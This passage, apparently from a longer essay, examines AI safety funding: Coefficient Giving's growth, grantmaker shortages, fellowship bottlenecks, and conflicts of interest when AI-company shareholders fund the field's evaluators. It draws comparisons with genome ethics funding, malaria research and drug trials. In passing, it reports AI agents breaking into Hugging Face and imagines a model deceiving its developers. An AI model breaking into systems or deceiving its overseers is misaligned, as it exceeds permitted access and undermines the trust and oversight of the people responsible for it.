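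The grants are also larger. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is almost as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers also encouraged existing grantees to propose bigger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. Epoch AI's renewed grant provides over two and a half times as much per year as its previous support, which is allowing it to roughly triple its capacity. Redwood Research's two-year grant is also meant to let it expand.

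The team that funds technical research grew fastest. Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before. The team had published a detailed list of research it wanted to fund and simplified its approval of proposals. Berger says that better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, so the field was now short of money and people rather than promising research ideas. This was a recent change, as Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there, had earlier been surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding, though he also admitted to having too few grantmakers.

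Even the field's largest funder couldn't predict very well how much it would find to support. In March 2026 Berger still warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because new organisations take a lot of staff time before they can use much money. A few months later the funder was on course to commit over $1 billion.

### How much money each grantmaker moves

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, thinks only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants (*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell, 2026). He made this estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it, and he says a broader definition would give 70 to 90. While at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to examine them properly.

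Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, made the strongest version of this claim in May 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), he wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He added that if his team hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving's hiring notice that spring gave a lower figure, an average of over $10 million for each grantmaker working on catastrophic risks.

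Other figures come from dividing grants by staff. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025, according to Jake Mendel, who was one of them (*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, 2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 70 Coefficient Giving staff working on AI safety. That is more than Hazell's estimate for the whole world, so the two figures clearly cover different jobs.

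| Group | Money moved per person per year |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk grantmakers, average | over $10 million |
| All its AI safety staff, 2026 | about $14 million |
| 30–60 grantmakers worldwide, if they direct $1 billion | $17–33 million |
| A new AI grantmaker, as Muehlhauser expects | over $30 million |
| Its technical team, 2025 | about $50 million |

The technical team's figure has the firmest basis because it comes from money the team granted. It also implies nearly 70 grants per investigator in a year, or more than one a week. Other staff helped with the non-technical parts of large grants, but this is still a heavy load if each grant needs serious thought.

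An earlier hiring post, *New roles on my team*, also described a staff shortage. In it, the head of the technical team said the team granted about $25 million a year and thought it could easily double that or more with more staff. The later growth in spending supports this prediction, but doesn't show whether the extra grants were good.

### Waiting for applications or finding founders

Funders disagree about whether to seek out projects or wait for applications. In active grantmaking, a grantmaker decides what the field lacks, finds someone to start an organisation that would supply it, and helps that person get started. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology to check that countries are keeping to an AI agreement. He says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewing grants. His team closed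 an open call for governance proposals to make time for it.

Mendel describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to aim higher, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal. The two then founded Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. They say they would probably not have set such ambitious goals without the grant. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, but the valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, which may have little to do with AI safety.

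One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, meaning whether grantmakers can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. The reader thought the field currently had plenty of money and few good applicants. In that situation, the reader argued, choosing carefully matters less than when many good applicants compete for little money, and grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves unless active grantmaking works. The reader wanted much more evidence that it does.

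Berger says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations for which it first had to recruit a founder. But he warns against treating grantees like subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan, because they often know more about their work than the funder does. EA Funds, a smaller funder, has chosen the opposite approach for its new AI fund, which will take applications from anyone at any time. It expects many of its best grants to be for projects it would not have thought to request. The Future Fund had hoped its open call would bring in such projects, but the call mostly attracted people already close to the movement.

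### Could existing organisations take more money?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claimed shortage hard to understand. He replied to Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models, and MATS, which trains researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

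Muehlhauser answered that an organisation can do good work and still lack money for several reasons:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- It may have good uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient Giving's minimum standard.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

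Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser also doubted some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants because of things he knew about the grantees.

His last two reasons support the claim that staff time is scarce, but they also support Alexander's argument, because a quick top-up for a grantee with a known good record would use little of that time. The second reason is about absorptive capacity. These organisations could take more money, but Muehlhauser's team thinks it can find better uses for it elsewhere, even if that takes another year.

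Another critic thought AI safety grantmakers had far too few organisations to keep them busy. He assumed there were about 1,400 full-time workers in the field and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. The number would be even lower without the many workers at companies or in government, who don't need grants.

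A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who might join the field if someone funded them. Renewals can also take time, because grantmakers help grantees with plans and important hires. The critic countered that some ratio must be too low, since a field with one grantmaker per worker would have too many grantmakers. He is right, but his figures are weak evidence of how busy grantmakers are. The technical team's three investigators were handling about 70 grants each, many of them presumably to individuals or small groups.

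### The 1,500 applicants

Coefficient Giving hoped to fill at least ten posts in its spring 2026 hiring round, and urged people who were unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. Muehlhauser extended the deadline because he thought there were too few applications. The round received more than 1,500, according to the rejection email sent later. One reader concluded that the shortage was imaginary and that organisations were encouraging applications that took people hours and that they would never seriously consider.

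An organisation can receive many applications for a job and still find few people who can do it. Mendel writes that when he got his offer, he was the only candidate still under consideration. His team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. Hazell thinks the main shortage is of people with perhaps six or more years of experience who can manage others and decide what to fund. He adds that a busy manager can check a researcher's paper before publication more easily than a grantmaker's judgement of a person or plan. Muehlhauser replied that several of his best hires came straight from university and directed a lot of money within 18 months, but that his managers can supervise only a limited number of such recent graduates.

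Critics asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates. Hazell concedes that it has probably hired too slowly. By his count, its catastrophic risk programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26–36% a year. Mendel says his team will lower its hiring standard slightly. He fears the long-term effects of lowering it a lot, but admits that this caution may be a mistake.

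The right hiring standard depends on how much good is lost by waiting. Suppose a weaker candidate would move $30 million in a year and do 20% less good per dollar than existing staff. Hiring that person is better than leaving the money unspent for a year if the delay would reduce the good it does by more than 20%. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so by its own reasoning delay should greatly reduce the good its money does. The high standard then makes sense only if weak grantmakers do active harm, take up too much of their managers' time, or do lasting damage to the organisation. All of these are plausible, but nobody has published figures for them.

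### Are the extra grants as good?

Mendel makes the most encouraging claim about absorptive capacity. The technical team tripled in size over a year and roughly tripled its grants, and Mendel writes that the team thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the additional grants were about as good as those the team would have made without growing.

This is weak evidence. The team ended the year with three investigators, so tripling may have meant hiring only two people. Its own staff estimated the impact in a recruitment post, when many of the grants were less than a year old. They could also have missed a substantial decline. If the added grants were 30% worse than the original ones, the average would fall by only 20%, and nobody can measure the value of AI safety research that precisely. Berger also says that opportunities were improving that year, so the average could have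 held steady even if each extra grant was worse than the one before it.

The extra grants might not be worse, however, because a new grantmaker with different expertise can start a new list of applications instead of moving further down an existing ranked list, as NIH did with its stimulus money. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that, without him, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their answers. Mendel could attract better proposals in those areas and judge them faster. Hiring specialists like him would work for as long as some areas were neglected and specialists were willing to leave research to fund them. A critic who had spoken with Coefficient Giving several times thought the hardest parts of alignment were still such an area, because most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to judge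 work on them.

Funders in other fields can lower their standard more deliberately. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, estimates how much good each programme does per dollar compared with a fixed benchmark. When it expected more money, it lowered its minimum from 8 times the benchmark to 6, and thought this would allow about $90 million in additional grants in a year. Its estimates may be wrong, but donors can see that the least effective of the new grants should do about a quarter less good per dollar than the old minimum.

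AI safety funders don't have a comparable scale, and most of their published evidence is self-assessment. Manifund, which gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to make grants, reviewed its own record in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). The review includes grants that turned out to be poor fits as well as successes, so it is more useful than a list of successes, but Manifund chose and judged the examples itself. A stronger test would be to follow proposals that a funder narrowly accepted or rejected, and have outside researchers assess the later work without knowing which proposals had been accepted.

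### Many trainees, few supervisors

Training programmes receive far more applications than they accept. MATS began as a student side project, with a $250,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in 2019 and five fellows in its first cohort. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). In summer 2022 the rate was 33%. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, accepts around 3%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one unsuccessful applicant reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone.

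These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one programme, because the same people apply to several. If 1,000 people all apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but up to 300 people, or 30%, get a place.

The programmes also can't reliably tell which applicants will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. The applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. The comparison includes only people MATS accepted, and leaving out the weakest applicants makes any test look less useful than it is. Even so, some of the people MATS rejected were probably as good as some it accepted. NIH's reviewers also had trouble predicting which applications near the payline would do well.

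Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of growth, although mentors may compare fellows with one another rather than with earlier cohorts.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026. At 25% annual growth, a field of 1,400 people would add 350 posts in a year, and a field of 4,000 would add 1,000. People leaving the field will open up some more jobs, and some fellows will attend several programmes or return to university. But unless hiring speeds up a great deal, many fellows will not find work in the field.

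That seems to conflict with reports that about 80% of former fellows work in AI safety. MATS gives this figure for people who took part before 2025, when fewer graduates were competing for jobs. It warns that more successful alumni are more likely to answer its survey, so the figure should be read as an upper limit. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, found a similar share, but it covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Chris Clay, who wrote it, calls the results a rough guide.

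Employers have plenty of junior candidates but too few people to supervise them. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who told him that even with enough money, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers. Because of this limit, which Penrose described in the growth of firms, many organisations hire only people who need almost no supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. This keeps out juniors who might become the next supervisors. Some interviewees expected AI tools to make the problem worse by reducing demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all support MATS, but a training programme has little reason to falsely report a shortage of jobs for its own graduates.

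Funders face the same limit. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, so six of the ten were new. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026, after several of its longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that faster growth might damage quality, but calls this a guess.

Experienced people from other fields could help, but some have found it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who found this the most complicated career change they had made. Employers often want senior managers who know the field well, but few people have had time to gain both kinds of experience.

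It is less clear whether the field lacks founders. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is advertising for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, employing talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. It probably wouldn't do this if enough good founders were already applying. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds no solid evidence of a shortage, and guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them, or they may want to build different things from what the funder wants.

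### Pay and government hiring

Berger says some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that they think they would do about as much good there. Coefficient Giving does not plan to match those offers, but it is considering paying more and expects to help other organisations do the same. In one job listing, it offers $319,500 to $416,000 a year for senior research posts.

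Higher pay could bring in people who now rule out nonprofit work, but existing staff would expect it too. Raising pay by $50,000 each for 500 existing staff would cost $25 million a year, before any new hires. A funder committing $1 billion a year could afford that, but similar raises would be harder for a small organisation that Coefficient Giving doesn't support.

Governments have even less freedom to raise pay, and there is little public evidence of how they are coping. According to The Next Web, Berger told Semafor that the US and British government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He gave no figures in that account, and he runs a funder whose grantees compete with the institutes for the same people. Many government posts also require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree, and most are in a few capital cities, so more money would not open them to most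 of the people now leaving fellowships.

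## Donors with a stake in the findings

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood $36 million the previous November. Berger, the CEO, told Smith that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune, but much of the money expected next will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that groups like Redwood examine.

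A donor who supplies a large share of a field's money can distort the research in two ways. Researchers may come to share the donor's assumptions, because people who disagree find it harder to get paid. They may also avoid findings that would lose the donor money or embarrass them. Adding donors who think differently helps with the first problem, but it does little to protect research on AI companies if the new donors all own shares in those companies.

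### The genome project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, paid outside scholars to study the harm it might do. James Watson, its first director at NIH, promised this in October 1988. NIH's genome centre set aside 3% of its budget at first and 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American sponsor, added 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum at NIH. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH's spending on this research grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

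The money created a field where, according to Dolan and colleagues, there had been almost no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. Scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books, and Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea started similar programmes. According to Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the funding a "full employment act for bioethics", because universities hired dozens of new people with the $125 million that NIH had spent by 2003.

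Critics charged that the project was buying compliant scholars, and some remarks attributed to Watson fit that charge. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." The law professor Lori Andrews recalled him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". An opponent of his views on genetics recalled in First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy* that he had boasted of having money for the best ethicists it could buy. Both recollections come from people who had quarrelled with the project or its aims. Some bioethicists had a subtler worry, that grants would lead scholars to ask how to apply the project's results instead of questioning the project itself.

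The clearest conflict was over a working group of experts that advised on the grants and also drafted policy. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews, who chaired the group, resigned, accusing Collins's centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside review, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The two agencies had paid for it out of their administrative budgets, not the money the law guaranteed for grants. The advisory groups that followed mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities.

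Dolan and colleagues also offer a more favourable interpretation, that policy work moved to other government committees. They say the programme's research contributed to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics, which ended the common practice of patenting human genes. Defenders add that any American scholar could compete for the grants with their own project, and that a permanent programme could monitor the science as it developed.

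These successes are only modest evidence of independence. A law against genetic discrimination also helps a genome institute, because people who fear losing their jobs or insurance are less likely to volunteer their DNA. The ruling on gene patents went against companies, not against the institute that paid for the research. A review in 2000 found few studies of the broader social effects of genetic knowledge, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review would find gaps in work critical of genome science. Their suspicion carries some weight because their paper comes partly from a centre that the programme funds. However, they cite no comparison between the conclusions of scholars with and without genome money. The evidence that the sponsor influenced which questions scholars studied is therefore clearer than the evidence that it influenced their answers.

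### The malaria memo

Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), thought the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation's money was narrowing opinion in malaria research too, even though the foundation had no product to protect there. The foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year, whereas all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s. In a late 2007 memo to his director general, which the New York Times obtained, Kochi described leading malaria scientists as "locked up in a 'cartel'" (McNeil, 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). He argued that because their funding was linked, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and independent reviewers of research proposals were becoming hard to find.

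In one example Kochi described in detail, researchers backed by the foundation wanted WHO to recommend giving babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at three of their vaccination visits. In early studies this cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could in rare cases cause deadly reactions, and resistance to it was spreading. Kochi wrote that when WHO raised doubts, the foundation and its scientists responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

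Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation did not second-guess or "hold captive" the scientists it supported and encouraged external review. WHO's spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO policy included people who had no Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" about groupthink, but blamed the foundation's head of malaria rather than the foundation. Yamada called that description of her inaccurate.

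The memo shows that a senior official believed dissent had become risky. It doesn't show how many scientists kept quiet, and his example is not clear-cut, since WHO recommended the treatment in 2010 for parts of Africa with little drug resistance. The researchers may have been right about the medicine, and Kochi may also have been right that too few independent people were left to check it. Kochi was under pressure too, having lost an earlier post at WHO partly because he offended donors. Christopher Murray, who ran a new health statistics institute that the foundation had created with $105 million, argued that pressure from member governments weakened WHO's own assessments.

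There is better evidence that the foundation changed what people studied. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes the resulting emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease without protecting the person who received it. Such a vaccine makes much less sense if eradication is out of reach, so a great deal of research came to depend on two donors' judgement. When outside researchers published a critical analysis of the foundation's grants, recipients of major malaria awards were among those who replied in the Lancet, in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They disclosed their awards and reasonably objected that the analysis had ignored money passed on to other organisations. But the exchange illustrates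 Kochi's point that the people who know a heavily funded subject best usually have the funder's money.

### What sponsors get from medical trials

Medicine offers a better test of whether sponsors affect findings, because most trials declare who paid for them and many test similar products. The standard review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combines 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by a drug or device's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that it worked (95% confidence interval 1.17–1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies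 to match their results, although this figure rests on just six papers. Sponsored and other studies did not clearly differ in the harms they reported.

Sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of quality. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients at random, followed up with patients or reported the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. The bias must therefore come from something these checks miss. A company can run an honest trial and still compare its drug with a weak rival or choose an outcome on which it expects the drug to do well. Companies may also pick drugs that are more likely to work, in which case part of the gap isn't bias.

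The review measures how often results were favourable, not how much sponsors inflated them. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers examined the size of effects but differed too much to combine. Later evidence is similar. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the 12-percentage-point gap sound larger than it is.

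Animal research provides a partial exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers reported larger benefits from these heart drugs than industry-funded researchers did. The industry-funded papers still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28 for the independent papers. A sponsor's influence seems to depend on how it wants to use the research, and a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animals.

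These figures don't apply directly to AI safety. An Anthropic engineer who gives to a nonprofit isn't commissioning a test of the company's product and may never learn what the money paid for, which should weaken the effect. But evaluators of AI models have fewer agreed methods than medical researchers, so they have more freedom to choose the test, the model and the wording of the conclusion. If bias in drug trials gets past medicine's well-developed checks, careful reading won't reliably reveal similar bias in an AI evaluation.

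### One large funder

AI safety already depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. By rough totals, it supplied about 72% of the money from the field's six main funders in 2025 and may supply about 57% in 2026. The expected fall is partly due to the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for a third of what the other five expect to give. This shift makes the field less dependent on one funder but more dependent on shares in AI companies.

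In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving itself says that it and its main donors hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, when another fund was already paying for some of that work. It also sometimes finds good projects that its main donors decline, such as certain conservative policy groups. A European policy group may likewise do better with a funder that people recognise as European. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* counts more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

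Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Coefficient Giving. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually offer outside donors projects 2–5 times as cost-effective as its main donors' marginal AI safety grants. The claim helps it attract clients, and the extra dollar from Coefficient Giving isn't entirely new money, because it could have gone to another project. The argument about blind spots doesn't depend on the multiple being right.

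More donors won't add much variety if they all take the same advice. In the discussion published by Asterisk, Berger expected some donors to defer to existing organisations such as his, but "well under 50 percent". Reich argued that large gifts are an exercise of power, which citizens should scrutinise rather than simply be grateful for. Berger replied that this standard left too little room for people to act on their own idea of the good. His view is easier to accept when a gift buys bednets than when it funds an organisation whose reports may determine whether a government trusts an AI model. Donors also fund some of the publications that could scrutinise them. Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of the news site Transformer, and both publications disclose this.

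### Gifts from people who own the companies

Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models, revised in February 2026, recommend that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and require that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that the company's staff could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. Even without owning shares, a nonprofit that depends on donations from Anthropic's employees would have much the same reason as a shareholder to want the company to do well.

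The sharpest critics want to stop AI development rather than make it safer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A refusal wouldn't show who is right, since a funder might also turn PauseAI down because it thinks the campaign won't work. According to Transformer, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older research group, are unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic shares. More will probably go to groups that test models, do alignment research or write moderate policy proposals.

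Money from donors with a stake in the findings could reshape the field without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a field's budget pays for work that AI companies welcome and half for work that would restrain them. If new donors triple the budget and give 90% of their money to the work companies welcome, the share going to restraint falls from 50% to about 23%, even though spending on it rises by 40%. Journalists and officials would then find roughly three experts doing work that companies welcome for every one working on restraint. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay from March 2026, describes a similar trap, in which an AI company's workforce becomes the main funder of the company's overseers because people acting for good reasons produce a result that none of them chose.

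The case for these donors is that they work with the most advanced models every day and may notice a danger years before a traditional foundation does. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving their own industry, where they are the world's experts. He also warned that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability, and that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

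The donors' record so far doesn't suggest that they want only friendly research. By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates' campaigns. One AI safety researcher, whose employer Transformer doesn't name, reported giving $129,000, more than he earned that year, mostly to similar political causes. People who mainly wanted to protect a share price would have little reason to do this, although regulation can help a company that already does most of what the rules would require. Supporting a law that binds every company is easier than paying for an investigation of one's own employer, so the gifts are better evidence of the donors' sincerity than of how they would react to a damaging report on Anthropic.

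### Rules on gifts

Organisations that may have to judge AI companies have adopted very different rules.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free access to models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses | Refuses |
| FAR.AI | Paid work, up to 10% of revenue | No published rule in March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts for paid work | No limit stated on its funding page |
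| Center for AI Safety; MIRI | – | No published rule in March 2026 |

METR, the AI testing group, has tightened its donation policy as the money has grown. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would take gifts from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. By March 2026 it was refusing gifts from company executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now says it cannot accept any donation made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies. This includes grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. It is unclear whether the rule also covers an employee's gift to a pooled fund, such as one of Longview's, whose managers then choose METR.

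Refusing money from AI companies makes it harder for METR to compete with them for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. METR also still depends on the companies for the model access it needs for its tests, and a company that disliked a report could stop providing it.

Epoch AI, by contrast, takes paid work from AI companies, and its *Funders* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients. Epoch says it prefers projects it can publish, asks for full editorial control over what it publishes, and charges at least as much as industry consultants so as not to subsidise its clients. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and Epoch disclosed this only to contributors who explicitly asked. In *What is Epoch?*, it calls this a mistake and says it plans to disclose funding to all contributors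 and name the funders of any benchmark it releases.

Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in itemised gifts on Epoch's list of donations. Payments from AI companies are a separate category, and the list doesn't give their size. Judged by its donors alone, Epoch is more exposed to Coefficient Giving's opinions than to any AI company's. If it refused industry work, it would rely even more on that one funder.

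FAR.AI, which researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, limits funding from AI developers instead of banning it. *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of the organization's total. The cap also covers money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, which could matter as company-linked foundations grow. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that aren't confidential and has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. But it may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, and a warning could be most useful before release.

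Disclosing a gift is easier than refusing it but offers less protection. A reader who knows that OpenAI paid for a benchmark can discount the results, but the drug trials suggest that readers can't tell how much to discount. Refusing gifts protects an evaluator's own judgement but does nothing about the rest of the field, where its staff used to work and may work next. Conflicts can also be personal. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, and research groups could easily adopt the same rule.

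### Income tied to AI share prices

Even with perfect rules on gifts, the field's income would rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on another asset. If a nonprofit gets 60% of its income from people who give away a fixed percentage of their AI shares each year, its income falls by 30% when the share price halves. The loss would be slower than FTX's collapse, but it would affect many organisations at once.

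The harm depends on why the price fell. If AI progress has stalled, there is less need for safety research, and the field can shrink without great loss. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to justify investing part of its reserves in AI and chip companies, since the gains would come when its work matters most. But a serious accident, a lawsuit or the discovery that a model has been deceiving its developers could also lower the price. The field would then lose money just when governments and the public most wanted its help.

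Scrutiny can lower Anthropic's share price. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, so a report that lowered the price by 1% would reduce the pledge's value by about $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Because the founders have pledged 80% of their equity, most of their loss would fall on charities, which gives the founders less personal reason to resent the report but gives their future grantees a reason to regret it.

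This incentive is small for any one evaluator. An organisation that receives $20 million a year from Anthropic shareholders would lose about $200,000 a year if their giving fell by 1%, much less than it would lose if it became known for favouring its donors. A greater risk is that a single large donor takes offence, or that a grantmaker expects a donor to. Neither needs to make a threat, since the evaluator can guess how they would react.

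Donors' wealth depends less on the company's share price once they sell their shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, though they may still feel loyal to the company and the people they worked with. Some Anthropic employees may not want to sell even when they can. When the company let staff sell shares in early 2026, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find sellers, because many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than its official valuation.

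## Proposals for spending billions on AI safety

If the owners of AI company shares give as much as they have promised, AI safety could have far more money than its organisations can use well. In May 2026 the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman roughly estimated that nearly $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from people at Anthropic, while the field's nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year. He guessed that doubling that spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar.

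### How fast the value might fall

Stein-Perlman's guess covers only the first doubling. If each later doubling also halves the value of the next dollar, that value is inversely proportional to total spending. Under this assumption, the results below are the total value of the extra dollars, measured in dollars as useful as the next one spent today.

| Yearly spending | Value of the last dollar | Extra spending since the row above | What the extra spending is worth |
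|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | – | – |
| $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion | $0.69 billion |
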